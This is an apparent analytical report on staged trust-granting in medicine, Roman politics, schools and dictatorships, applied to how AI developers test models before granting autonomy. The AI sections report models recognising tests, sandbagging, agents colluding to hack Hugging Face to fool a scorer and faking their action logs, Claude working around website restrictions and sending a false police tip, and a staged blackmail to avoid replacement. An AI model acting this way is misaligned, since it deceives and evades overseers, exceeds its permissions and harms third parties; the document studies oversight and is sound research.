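Supervisors consider character as well as skill. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, written for medical physicists, lists honesty in reporting results, owning up to mistakes and knowing when to ask for help. These traits matter most at level 3, where the supervisor is elsewhere and may rely on the trainee to call. A trainee who hides errors may also have a better-looking record than one who reports them.

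The decisions are less exact than the levels suggest. According to *Ward rounds in internal medicine*, there is no gold standard for when to entrust a task, so a hospital can't easily tell whether its supervisors trust people too early or too late. Some supervisors are also more trusting than others. And the biggest step may depend on the date. *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* points out that American trainees begin independent practice the day they graduate, although their autonomy during training varies widely.

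### Rome's ladder of offices

The Roman Republic required its politicians to hold a series of offices in order, the *cursus honorum*. Under the rules that Sulla tightened in 81 BC, a man could become a quaestor, who mostly handled public money, from the age of 30. He could become a praetor, who judged cases and might command troops, from 39, and a consul, the highest of these offices, from 42. Each office lasted a year, and there were 20 quaestors, eight praetors and two consuls at a time, so most quaestors never became consul.

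The members of a hospital's committee have seen the trainee work, but most Roman voters had not seen a quaestor keep his accounts. Family names, free entertainment and bribes also influenced them. Cicero, who later prosecuted Gaius Verres, said that Verres ran off with his army's money when he was a quaestor. Verres still became praetor in 74 BC, and then plundered Sicily for three years as its governor. His conduct as quaestor was a clear warning, but the voters either didn't know about it or didn't act on it.

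The Roman offices also differed from one another more than the medical levels do. A trainee at level 3 does the same procedure as a doctor at level 4, but a quaestor's accounts were little evidence of how he would lead an army. The American firms that promoted their best sellers to manager had the same problem, because selling and managing are different work.

### A year in the classroom

Schools offer better evidence, because a teacher's first year involves the same work as the tenth. *Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information* (Staiger and Rockoff, 2010) uses data from Los Angeles and New York to compare what schools know about teachers at hiring with what they know a year later.

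Schools know very little about how well applicants will teach when they hire them. In 1997 Los Angeles hired 3,335 elementary teachers, up from at most 1,400 a year, because California had started paying districts to make classes smaller. The share of new teachers without a teaching credential rose from 59 to 72 per cent, but the new recruits' pupils progressed as well as those of teachers hired just before. If the district had been good at choosing teachers, hiring so many more should have lowered the standard.

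A year of pupils' test results is more informative, though still unreliable. Staiger and Rockoff assume that 40 per cent of the variation in teachers' one-year results reflects lasting differences between them, and that the rest is noise from things like a disruptive child or a dog barking outside during the test. That implies a correlation of about 0.63 between a teacher's first-year result and their true effectiveness. On the same assumptions, interview scores from one New York recruitment programme correlated at only about 0.1 with effectiveness in maths, although that figure covers only people the programme accepted.

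Staiger and Rockoff then simulated a school system in which principals must either dismiss each new teacher after a year or keep them permanently. Pupils' yearly progress rose most when principals dismissed about 80 per cent. The gain was 0.08 standard deviations, about a tenth of the gap between poor and better-off American pupils. The best dismissal rate was high because a weak teacher with tenure may stay for decades, whereas a school that wrongly dismisses a good one only has to go through another beginner's first year. The best rate stayed above 70 per cent even when Staiger and Rockoff halved the reliability of the test results or doubled the rate at which experienced teachers left.

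Many of those dismissals would be mistakes. If teachers' abilities and results follow bell curves, about 33 of the 80 people dismissed from every 100 recruits would be better than the average recruit. Fewer people might apply for a job they would probably lose. Staiger and Rockoff reply that even doubling salaries would be worth the cost, and that schools should stop requiring expensive training before people have tried teaching.

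They also found that principals should be allowed, but not required, to extend a trial. Letting principals wait up to four years before deciding on a teacher raised the gain from 0.08 to about 0.10. These principals still dismissed two-thirds of new teachers after the first year, and used the extra time for doubtful cases. Forcing them to wait before dismissing anyone made results worse, because weak teachers stayed longer.

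Another weakness of the simulation is that its data come from teachers who could expect tenure almost automatically after two or three years, so they had little reason to make a special effort to impress. If four in five expected to lose their jobs, many would drill pupils for the test, and their first-year results might be a weaker guide to how they would teach later.

### Best behaviour on trial

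Data from an Italian bank show how much people's behaviour can change when a trial ends. The bank could dismiss new staff at any time during their first three months. After that, Italian law made dismissal very hard. In *Absenteeism and employment protection*, Ichino and Riphahn (2004) followed 858 people hired between January 1993 and February 1995 and counted the days each reported sick during their first year.

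The workers missed 0.68 per cent of their working time during the 12 weeks of probation and 1.50 per cent in the 40 weeks afterwards. Over a working year of 240 days, those rates would amount to 1.6 and 3.6 days. Since these were the same people, a difference in who was hired can't explain the change. Ichino and Riphahn also allowed for the season, the branch and any gradual trend as people settled in, and the result hardly changed.

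The extra absences were not necessarily dishonest. Perhaps people with bad colds had come to work while on probation and stayed at home afterwards, which may have been better for everybody. Either way, probation led the bank to expect less than half the absence it later got.

A trial could still show who is better than whom, even if everyone is on their best behaviour. But the average recruit missed only about 0.4 days during probation, so most can't have missed a full day. The bank therefore had almost no way to tell them apart by attendance. Riphahn and Thalmaier (1999), in *Behavioral Effects of Probation Periods*, found a similar jump in absences among German white-collar and public-sector workers.

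A longer trial may not solve this. German public employees become almost impossible to dismiss once they are 40 and have served 15 years. Ichino and Riphahn found that those with this protection missed 16.1 days of work a year, compared with 10.3 for other public employees. After allowing for age, health and similar differences, the gap was still nearly four days. This evidence is weaker than the bank's because it compares different people.

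Brazilian mayors show the same pattern in a more serious matter than attendance, the handling of public money. Since a constitutional amendment in 1997, mayors have been able to serve at most two terms in a row. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about a week. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used the reports on 476 municipalities to add up the money connected with rigged contracts, theft and inflated bills.

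In municipalities with second-term mayors, about 7.4 per cent of the audited money was linked to corruption, according to the working paper by Ferraz and Finan (2009). The share was 27 per cent lower under first-term mayors, who could run for re-election. Voters had re-elected the second-term mayors after seeing them govern for four years. If that first term had been a good test of honesty, the second-term mayors should have been less corrupt than the first-term ones.

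Second-term mayors might also steal more because they have learned how, or because the skills that win elections also help with corruption. To check, Ferraz and Finan compared them with first-term mayors who had held office before, and with first-term mayors who later won re-election. They also looked at towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly won or lost. They concluded that neither experience nor ability explained the gap. First-term and second-term mayors differed little in places with local media or a public prosecutor, which suggests that elections mattered most where nothing else restrained mayors.

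The result has not held in every period. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, used GPT-4 to classify the programme's audits from 2003 to 2015. They confirmed that first-term mayors were less corrupt in the original period, but found almost no difference from 2005 to 2012, and then a large one again from 2013. Over the whole period, auditors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any corruption under first-term mayors, but the share of money involved was not clearly lower.

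Part of the explanation may be that mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution than those elected in 2000 or 2012. A mayor who fears prison has a reason to behave in either term. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, and the measurements are rough, since even researchers who read the same reports by hand often disagree about how much corruption they show. But the explanation fits what Ferraz and Finan found about prosecutors, which suggests that the prospect of re-election restrains mayors most when they have little else to fear.

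### The step that nobody can take back

Ferraz and Finan use a simple model that also explains why a trial is least informative when the most is at stake. Suppose a corrupt mayor in his first term can steal an amount *r*. Voters will remove him if he takes it, but otherwise he gets a second term, in which he can expect to steal an average amount *μ* and will also enjoy being mayor, which is worth *E* to him. He values future rewards at a fraction *δ* of present ones, so he will behave well for now if *r* is no more than *δ*(*μ* + *E*).

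The more valuable the next term is, the larger the share of corrupt mayors who will behave well to get it. Suppose half of all candidates are honest. If 40 per cent of the corrupt ones behave well during their first term, a clean record raises the chance that a mayor is honest from 50 to 71 per cent. If a more attractive second term leads 95 per cent of the corrupt ones to behave well, a clean record raises that chance only to 51 per cent.

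Smaller grants of power can't show how a candidate will act once nobody can take the power back. An institution can give the candidate more money, more staff or a larger territory to manage, but as long as it can still refuse the last step, the candidate has a reason to behave well, because that step is worth more than all the others. Adding more steps will expose people who are incompetent, reckless or impatient, but someone patient, as Tiberius seems to have been, can still pass every one.

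Medical training avoids the problem because its last step can be undone. A doctor at level 4 who starts harming patients can lose the permission, the job and eventually the licence. In politics, a ruler may become impossible to remove even though nobody decided to allow it. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* explains how this happens in dictatorships. A new dictator usually depends on allies, such as generals and party leaders, who can overthrow him if he takes too much power. Svolik calls this contested autocracy. The dictator becomes an established autocrat once he is so powerful that his allies can no longer credibly threaten to overthrow him.

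The change can happen through a series of small steps. Suppose a dictator's allies have positions worth 100 to them, and would lose everything in a failed coup. The dictator takes over one ministry, which reduces the value of their positions to 95. A coup has an 80 per cent chance of restoring what they had, so it is worth 80 on average, and they do better by letting the change pass. But the ministry makes the dictator stronger, so next time a coup has only a 75 per cent chance, and they have even less reason to try. If they had known at the start that he would eventually take everything, they would have rebelled over the first ministry.

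These numbers are invented, but Svolik's argument is similar. Allies can't be sure that a rebellion will succeed, and no court can make a dictator keep his promises, so he can get away with some attempts to gain power. After several successes, nobody can stop him. Svolik expects most dictators to fail along the way, but some to succeed in all kinds of dictatorship. Stalin began as the first among equals, and after the purges of the 1930s he could have any Soviet official killed. His inner circle never removed him, and he died of a stroke. Saddam Hussein was overthrown by a foreign invasion and Muammar Gaddafi by an uprising, not by their inner circles.

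In all these cases, the people who could have stopped the ruler became weaker at each step. A hospital committee, by contrast, is as able to refuse a trainee's tenth request as the first. Anyone who grants power in stages therefore has to check, before each stage, how the person has used the power so far and whether it would still be possible to refuse further requests afterwards.

### Safeguards that don't depend on choosing well

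No trial can fully test how someone would use irrevocable power, so the alternative is to avoid granting it. Short terms, shared authority and the ability to remove people from power can limit the harm done by someone everybody misjudged.

A fixed term ends a bad ruler's power without anyone having to prove that he is bad. But it also removes good rulers and replaces experienced people with beginners. In Los Angeles and New York, pupils of first-year teachers learned 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations less than similar pupils of experienced teachers. That difference is almost as large as the whole gain from Staiger and Rockoff's drastic dismissals. Officials may also behave worse in their last term, as the Brazilian mayors show.

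That last-term effect isn't universal. Dahis and colleagues report that Timothy Besley and Anne Case first found that American state governors taxed and spent more when they couldn't stand again. The effect weakened and even reversed once the data ran to the mid-1990s. Other researchers think this happened because many states had moved from one-term to two-term limits, so voters could keep the more competent governors. Second-term officials may thus be better chosen than first-term ones but less restrained, and either effect can be larger.

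Term limits stop working when the ruler can change them, as Xi Jinping did in 2018, or can rule through someone else. Vladimir Putin reached the limit of two consecutive terms as Russia's president in 2008. He became prime minister under an ally, Dmitry Medvedev, and returned to the presidency four years later.

Sharing authority can prevent harm before it happens, which matters most for acts that take minutes and can't be undone. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is an extreme case. But sharing authority also causes delay and confusion. Rome's two consuls could each block the other, and when they led an army together they sometimes commanded on alternate days. In 216 BC, according to the historian Polybius, the consul Paullus thought the ground near Cannae was wrong for a battle. His colleague Varro led the army out on his own day of command, and Hannibal destroyed it. Polybius was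 close to Paullus's descendants, so he may have been unfair to Varro, but alternating command was clearly a bad way to run a battle.

Shared authority fails if the partners collude, or if one of them can ignore the other. Julius Caesar had held the lower offices in the usual order when he became consul in 59 BC. When his colleague Bibulus tried to block his land law, Caesar's supporters attacked Bibulus in the Forum. Bibulus spent most of the year at home, announcing bad omens, while Caesar governed alone.

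Svolik argues that committees with regular meetings and fixed rules help a dictator's allies see early on that the ruler is taking more than his share. If a politburo's scheduled meetings don't take place, or the ruler appoints people without a vote, its members have a warning, but they still need the strength to act on it.

Removal is more flexible than a fixed term because it can spare good officials and happen at any time. But it depends on someone noticing the misconduct, which audits and continuous vetting are meant to do. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, a later study of the Brazilian programme, estimates that the audits reduced corruption by about R$567,000 a year in each municipality, or nearly 4 per cent of the federal money the average municipality received. Some of the reduction may have come from voters removing corrupt mayors, and some from mayors behaving better after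 seeing what happened to others.

The main drawback of easy removal is that people can use it for bad reasons. Judges often have secure posts so that a government can't dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling, and officials who are always afraid of dismissal may avoid decisions that are right but unpopular. Making removal difficult protects them, but it also protects people who deserve to go. In the US, removing a president takes a two-thirds majority in the Senate after the House has impeached him. The House has impeached three presidents, one of them twice, and the Senate has convicted none of them.

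Removal stops working when the ruler controls the people who would have to carry it out. After his year as consul, Caesar received a five-year command in Gaul, which his allies later extended by another five. By the end, his soldiers were more loyal to him than to the Senate. When the Senate ordered him to give up his army in 49 BC, he marched on Italy, partly because he expected his enemies to prosecute him once he was a private citizen. Early in 44 BC he became dictator for life. With no legal way left to remove him, a group of senators stabbed him to death that March. After another 13 years of intermittent civil war, his adopted son ruled Rome alone.

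## How are AI systems judged before they are given more autonomy?

AI companies usually start using a new model before anyone outside can. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Internal use has probably been shorter for more recent models, but it is often when a model has the widest access. Staff may let it work on the company's code, run experiments and help train its successor, and some use versions without the usual safety filters. A company may therefore make its biggest decision about a model's autonomy before the public knows the model exists.

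California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing the risks of using their AI models internally, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. Developers must follow the plans they publish, but neither law sets a minimum standard, so a plan can be weak and still comply.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a safety case whenever they start using a substantially riskier model internally. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It should answer three questions that a detective might ask about a suspect.

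| | Question | Typical evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Could the model do serious harm without anyone noticing? | Tests of hacking, research skill and the ability to hide its reasoning | Models keep improving |
| Motive | Is it inclined to? | Staged chances to misbehave, records of cheating, study of the model's inner workings | A model may only appear well behaved |
| Opportunity | Would the safeguards let it? | Permissions, monitoring, attempts by testers to beat the safeguards | Safeguards can fail in ways nobody foresaw |

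Motive depends on a model's disposition, and opportunity depends on how it is controlled. The argument that a model lacks the means is often the simplest to make, but it is also the first to stop being true. When METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it considered some sabotage tests unnecessary because the model wasn't capable enough. That is harder to claim with each new model. Delaney and colleagues expect motive, the hardest of the three to measure, to matter most in the long run, because a very capable model with wide access will have both the means and the opportunity.

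Their standard for "safe enough" is that internal use should not add much to the risk already posed by publicly available AI. This avoids counting existing dangers against a new model, but the baseline changes as new models are released. If each model is only slightly riskier than the last public one and is then made public too, a developer can pass every time while the total risk keeps growing. A dictator's allies can lose their power in much the same way, through a series of steps that each seem acceptable. Delaney and colleagues ask for reports every three months, partly to catch small changes that add up, but reports that used the same standard would have the same problem.

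### What Anthropic checked in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. Delaney and colleagues draw on the system card, the document in which Anthropic describes how it tested the model.

Anthropic first ran a 24-hour review that included checks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, for example to hide how good it is at hacking. Anthropic also ran a virology trial in which one group had help from a version of Mythos without safety filters, another used an older Claude model, and a third had no AI help. If the first group had done far better than the others, that would have suggested that Mythos could help someone make a biological weapon.

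To assess motive, Anthropic recorded misbehaviour staff had observed and looked inside the model for signs of deception. It also examined whether internal patterns resembling negative emotions were linked to bad behaviour, since such patterns might give early warning of it.

Models like Mythos write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" to catch bad intentions. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes there, the model may learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning without behaving any better. Anthropic accidentally trained Mythos Preview in this way, and said it was uncertain how much this had affected the final model's reasoning. At least two such accidents affected three Claude models in total.

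On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. The decision was therefore based on what the model was able to do. Anthropic was uncertain about the training accident but still used the model and shared it with partners.

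### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that someone is testing it. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on the index that the National Research Council used for polygraphs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at telling tests from real use.

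Recognising a test also changes what models do. In another study from 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained the model o3 to stop acting covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they misbehaved less when they believed this. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real work.

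Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites a joint finding that models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to want over what users ask for as reinforcement learning continues. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 100 of the tasks it takes for real work, but never in those it recognises as tests. A developer gives it 500 test tasks. If it recognises none of them, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through without misbehaving, so a clean result is strong evidence that it is safe. If it recognises 90 per cent, only 50 tasks really test it, and its chance of a clean result is about 61 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, that chance rises to about 95 per cent, and the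 developer learns almost nothing from a clean result.

Running more tests of the same kind helps only a little. Developers can make tests more realistic, or study what the model has done in real internal use, where there is no test to recognise. But a model in internal use already has the access the developer was deciding whether to grant.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models misbehaved during a test even though they knew they were being tested. OpenAI had given a test of hacking skill to tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

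The test designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They seem to have been searching for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could fool the automatic scorer.

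Once the attack was under way, over 90 per cent of the agents active on their message board joined in. The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of bounds but also wanted to help the others. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents faked part of the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues saw only small trials of this, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not people.

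The usual checks before release would have missed most of this, because about 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released and which METR (2026) had evaluated beforehand. For this test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally restrict hacking.

Testing agents one at a time would also have missed a lot, because the group did things that its members probably couldn't have done alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. A developer that wants to run thousands of agents together needs evidence about how they behave as a group.

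The agents in the attack knew that something would score them, and this gave them a reason to misbehave. The missile officers at Malmstrom also cheated on a test that mattered too much to them. The attack therefore complicates the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will behave well because it recognises a test.

OpenAI has said that, as early as May, agents were using unauthorised message boards during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

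Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices and were limited to seven agreed questions. They were not there to judge OpenAI's safeguards or to explain how training had produced the behaviour. There was far too much material for them to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

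### Claude on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases the model had hit a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

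In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had released the model in October 2025, so it had already been through the company's release tests and months of public use, but Anthropic evidently still did not expect this. The police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report the tip. If incidents can go unnoticed for that long, a developer that has recorded few of them may not have looked hard enough.

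### Outsiders on the inside

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information.

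METR's first findings concerned a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. Part of the report estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to check each new model. The public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and describing a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

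METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have known that the models were so close to that threshold.

METR also made its own estimate, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

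The public has to take METR's word for this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. Redactions mattered less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In that case, METR could say that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

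Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's willingness to question Anthropic's public statement is some evidence of independence. But the objection about authority seems right, because METR can only publish its disagreement and lacks the regulatory backing that a bank supervisor has.

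### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

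The fourth organisation, Transluce, will assess the tests themselves. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations measure deception, manipulation and cheating. Researchers who study human selection would call this a validity study, though Transluce can't easily compare the test results with what the models will do later with more freedom.

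Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An employee can tell Apollo about a problem, but Apollo may not be able to include it in the report.

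Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says they lack the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Each assessor sees only what OpenAI has agreed to show it for its task. Apollo's team can examine selected models and training records, for instance, but an employee might come across a problem that nobody had thought to ask the assessors to check.

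Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that better access would still achieve little if nobody acted on the results, and proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to try to disprove. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case would refute that claim, which makes it much easier to disprove than a general statement that a model is "well aligned".

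### Permissions that grow and shrink

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. For now it asks Claude to put a very high priority on not undermining human oversight, partly because imperfect training might have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing. Anthropic also expects to expand what AI systems in general may do on their own, but it considers giving them irrevocable power a much more serious step and would rather avoid it for now. The constitution doesn't say how much evidence would justify each increase in autonomy.

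In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose three more definite stages for AI in medicine. At the first stage, the system only watches and flags possible problems. Once there is enough evidence that it is reliable, it may recommend what to do, and people review its output. At the third stage, it may act directly in a few well-defined situations, still under supervision. Unlike the scheme for trainee doctors, theirs has no stage for unsupervised work.

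*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that an agent's permissions should shrink as easily as they grow. The owner sets the maximum permissions, and within them the agent may do only what current evidence supports. Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets and lets it trade on its own. If the market crashes, the tests no longer show that the agent is safe, even though the agent hasn't changed. The authorization system would then lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval, or let it only make recommendations.

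Shajari also addresses the delay between permission and action, during which an agent's permissions may change. The system gives each set of permissions a version number. If an agent places an order under version 41 and version 42 reduces its permissions before the order goes through, the system rejects the order and the agent has to ask again. Similarly, an agent that updates itself doesn't automatically keep its permissions, because evidence about the old agent may not apply to the updated one.

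Shajari has tested the scheme only in simulated trading. Its decisions also can be no better than the evidence they rely on. If an agent behaves well because it recognises tests, the scheme will follow its rules correctly and still give the agent too much authority.

### A ceiling on capability

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people should keep building smarter AI but limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits together. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

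This approach would grant power in steps, with a check of the model's abilities before each step instead of a judgment of its motives. Abilities are easier for a company to measure than intentions. But companies would still have to agree on what counts as an adequate safeguard, and each would want to pass the next limit.

They would also need a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. OpenAI had already released figures for its own models.

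Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or planning without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving those abilities.

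If Kaplan is right, the limit could worsen models' motives while keeping their perplexity steady. Apollo's work with OpenAI suggests that more reinforcement learning can make models give more weight to satisfying a grader, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool one.

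## Does the experience with people carry over to AI systems?

Governments and companies have long given people access to things they could steal, leak or wreck. Anyone who treats that experience as a guide to trusting AI systems relies on three premises:

1. An AI system with access can do the same sorts of harm as a trusted person.
2. Institutions know how to keep such harm rare among people.
3. Their methods rely on features that AI systems share with people.

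The premise about harm is fairly easy to accept. Most of the disagreement is about the shared features, because an AI system could do exactly what a spy does for reasons no vetter has encountered.

### AI systems as insiders

To security specialists, an insider is someone who uses legitimate access to do harm. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, extend the term to AI. Paul Martin used to run the British agency that advises on protective security, and Sarah Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they think the definition works just as well for an "entity". They compare human and AI insiders on six main traits.

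| Trait | Human insider | AI insider |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Knows that the act is forbidden and harmful | May come from its design, instructions or training, or may be absent |
| Outside influence | A foreign service recruits or coerces them | An attacker plants instructions or corrupts its training data |
| Covertness | Hides the act, sometimes for decades | Works faster than people, and has probably trained on every known insider case |
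| Timing | Turns before joining, while employed or after leaving | Turns before or after the organisation starts using it |
| Access | Tends to grow as they change jobs | Often very wide from the start |
| Competence | Depends on skill and experience | Depends on the model and its tools |

Martin and Mercer saw no clear AI counterpart to the employee who turns hostile when leaving, because they thought models at the time had no self-awareness. But in May 2025 Anthropic described a staged test in which Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. This behaviour was close to what Martin and Mercer had thought unlikely, whatever the model was aware of.

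In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, of Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, make the stronger claim that AI models already count as insiders. They use the American government's definition, which covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly" and requires only that an insider have authorised access and the ability to damage national security with it. AI models now have both. They run on classified military networks, and more than 1.3 million people use the Pentagon's AI platform. In tests, models have sabotaged work, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and lied about it. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a test designed to provoke misbehaviour doesn't show how a model will act in ordinary use, but the incidents that came to light later in 2026 make this less reassuring.

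They conclude that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is true of the damage, since a leaked file is just as public whoever leaked it. They are also right about a gap in the rules, most of which cover only "a person" or "personnel". But the same damage can have different causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

The difference matters for their proposal to adapt the guidelines for deciding security clearances. The guidelines on lying, breaking security rules and misusing computers carry over fairly well, because they describe the misconduct itself. Most of the others use someone's private life to predict misconduct, and a model has no debts, drinking habits or relatives abroad. Foreign ties had the strongest evidence in the American spy cases, and the nearest equivalent for a model is probably whether outsiders could have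 tampered with its training or can secretly give it instructions.

Pistillo and colleagues want the government to define which behaviours would disqualify a model, test the model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously and withdraw its access promptly if something goes wrong. They don't suggest copying the guidelines word for word, and apart from the testing, their proposals are mostly forms of control.

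### Which methods carry over

Martin and Mercer's lists of security measures show the same pattern. They list nine checks that an organisation might make before trusting a person and six for an AI system, and only psychometric tests appear on both lists. But of the 11 measures they list for people who already have access, all except exit procedures carry over to AI systems, including access limits, monitoring and channels for reporting concerns.

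They also say that many personnel security practices have little evidence behind them, and they call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" for humans and AI alike. So the premise that institutions know how to keep harm rare is only partly true. Harm may well be rare, but as with the missile crews, nobody can say how much of that is due to choosing the right people.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried relying on the premise about shared features and gave it up. They wrote a safety case for an invented robotics company that wants an AI system to write its code. They started from a Google DeepMind safety case, which assumed that oversight good enough for employees would also be good enough for AI. They dropped that assumption because they could think of no measurement that would confirm or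 refute it, and "an argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case".

They replaced it with something the company could measure. Engineers would plant harmful changes in the code and count how many the checks caught. The checks would cover every change, because the system can write far more than reviewers can read carefully. They would also examine all the system's changes together, in case it had spread one flaw across several innocent-looking edits. Reviewers wouldn't see the system's explanation of its work until after their first look, in case it swayed them. Few managers would go this far with a human programmer. The scheme is only a design, and Barrett and colleagues have not gathered the evidence that it would work.

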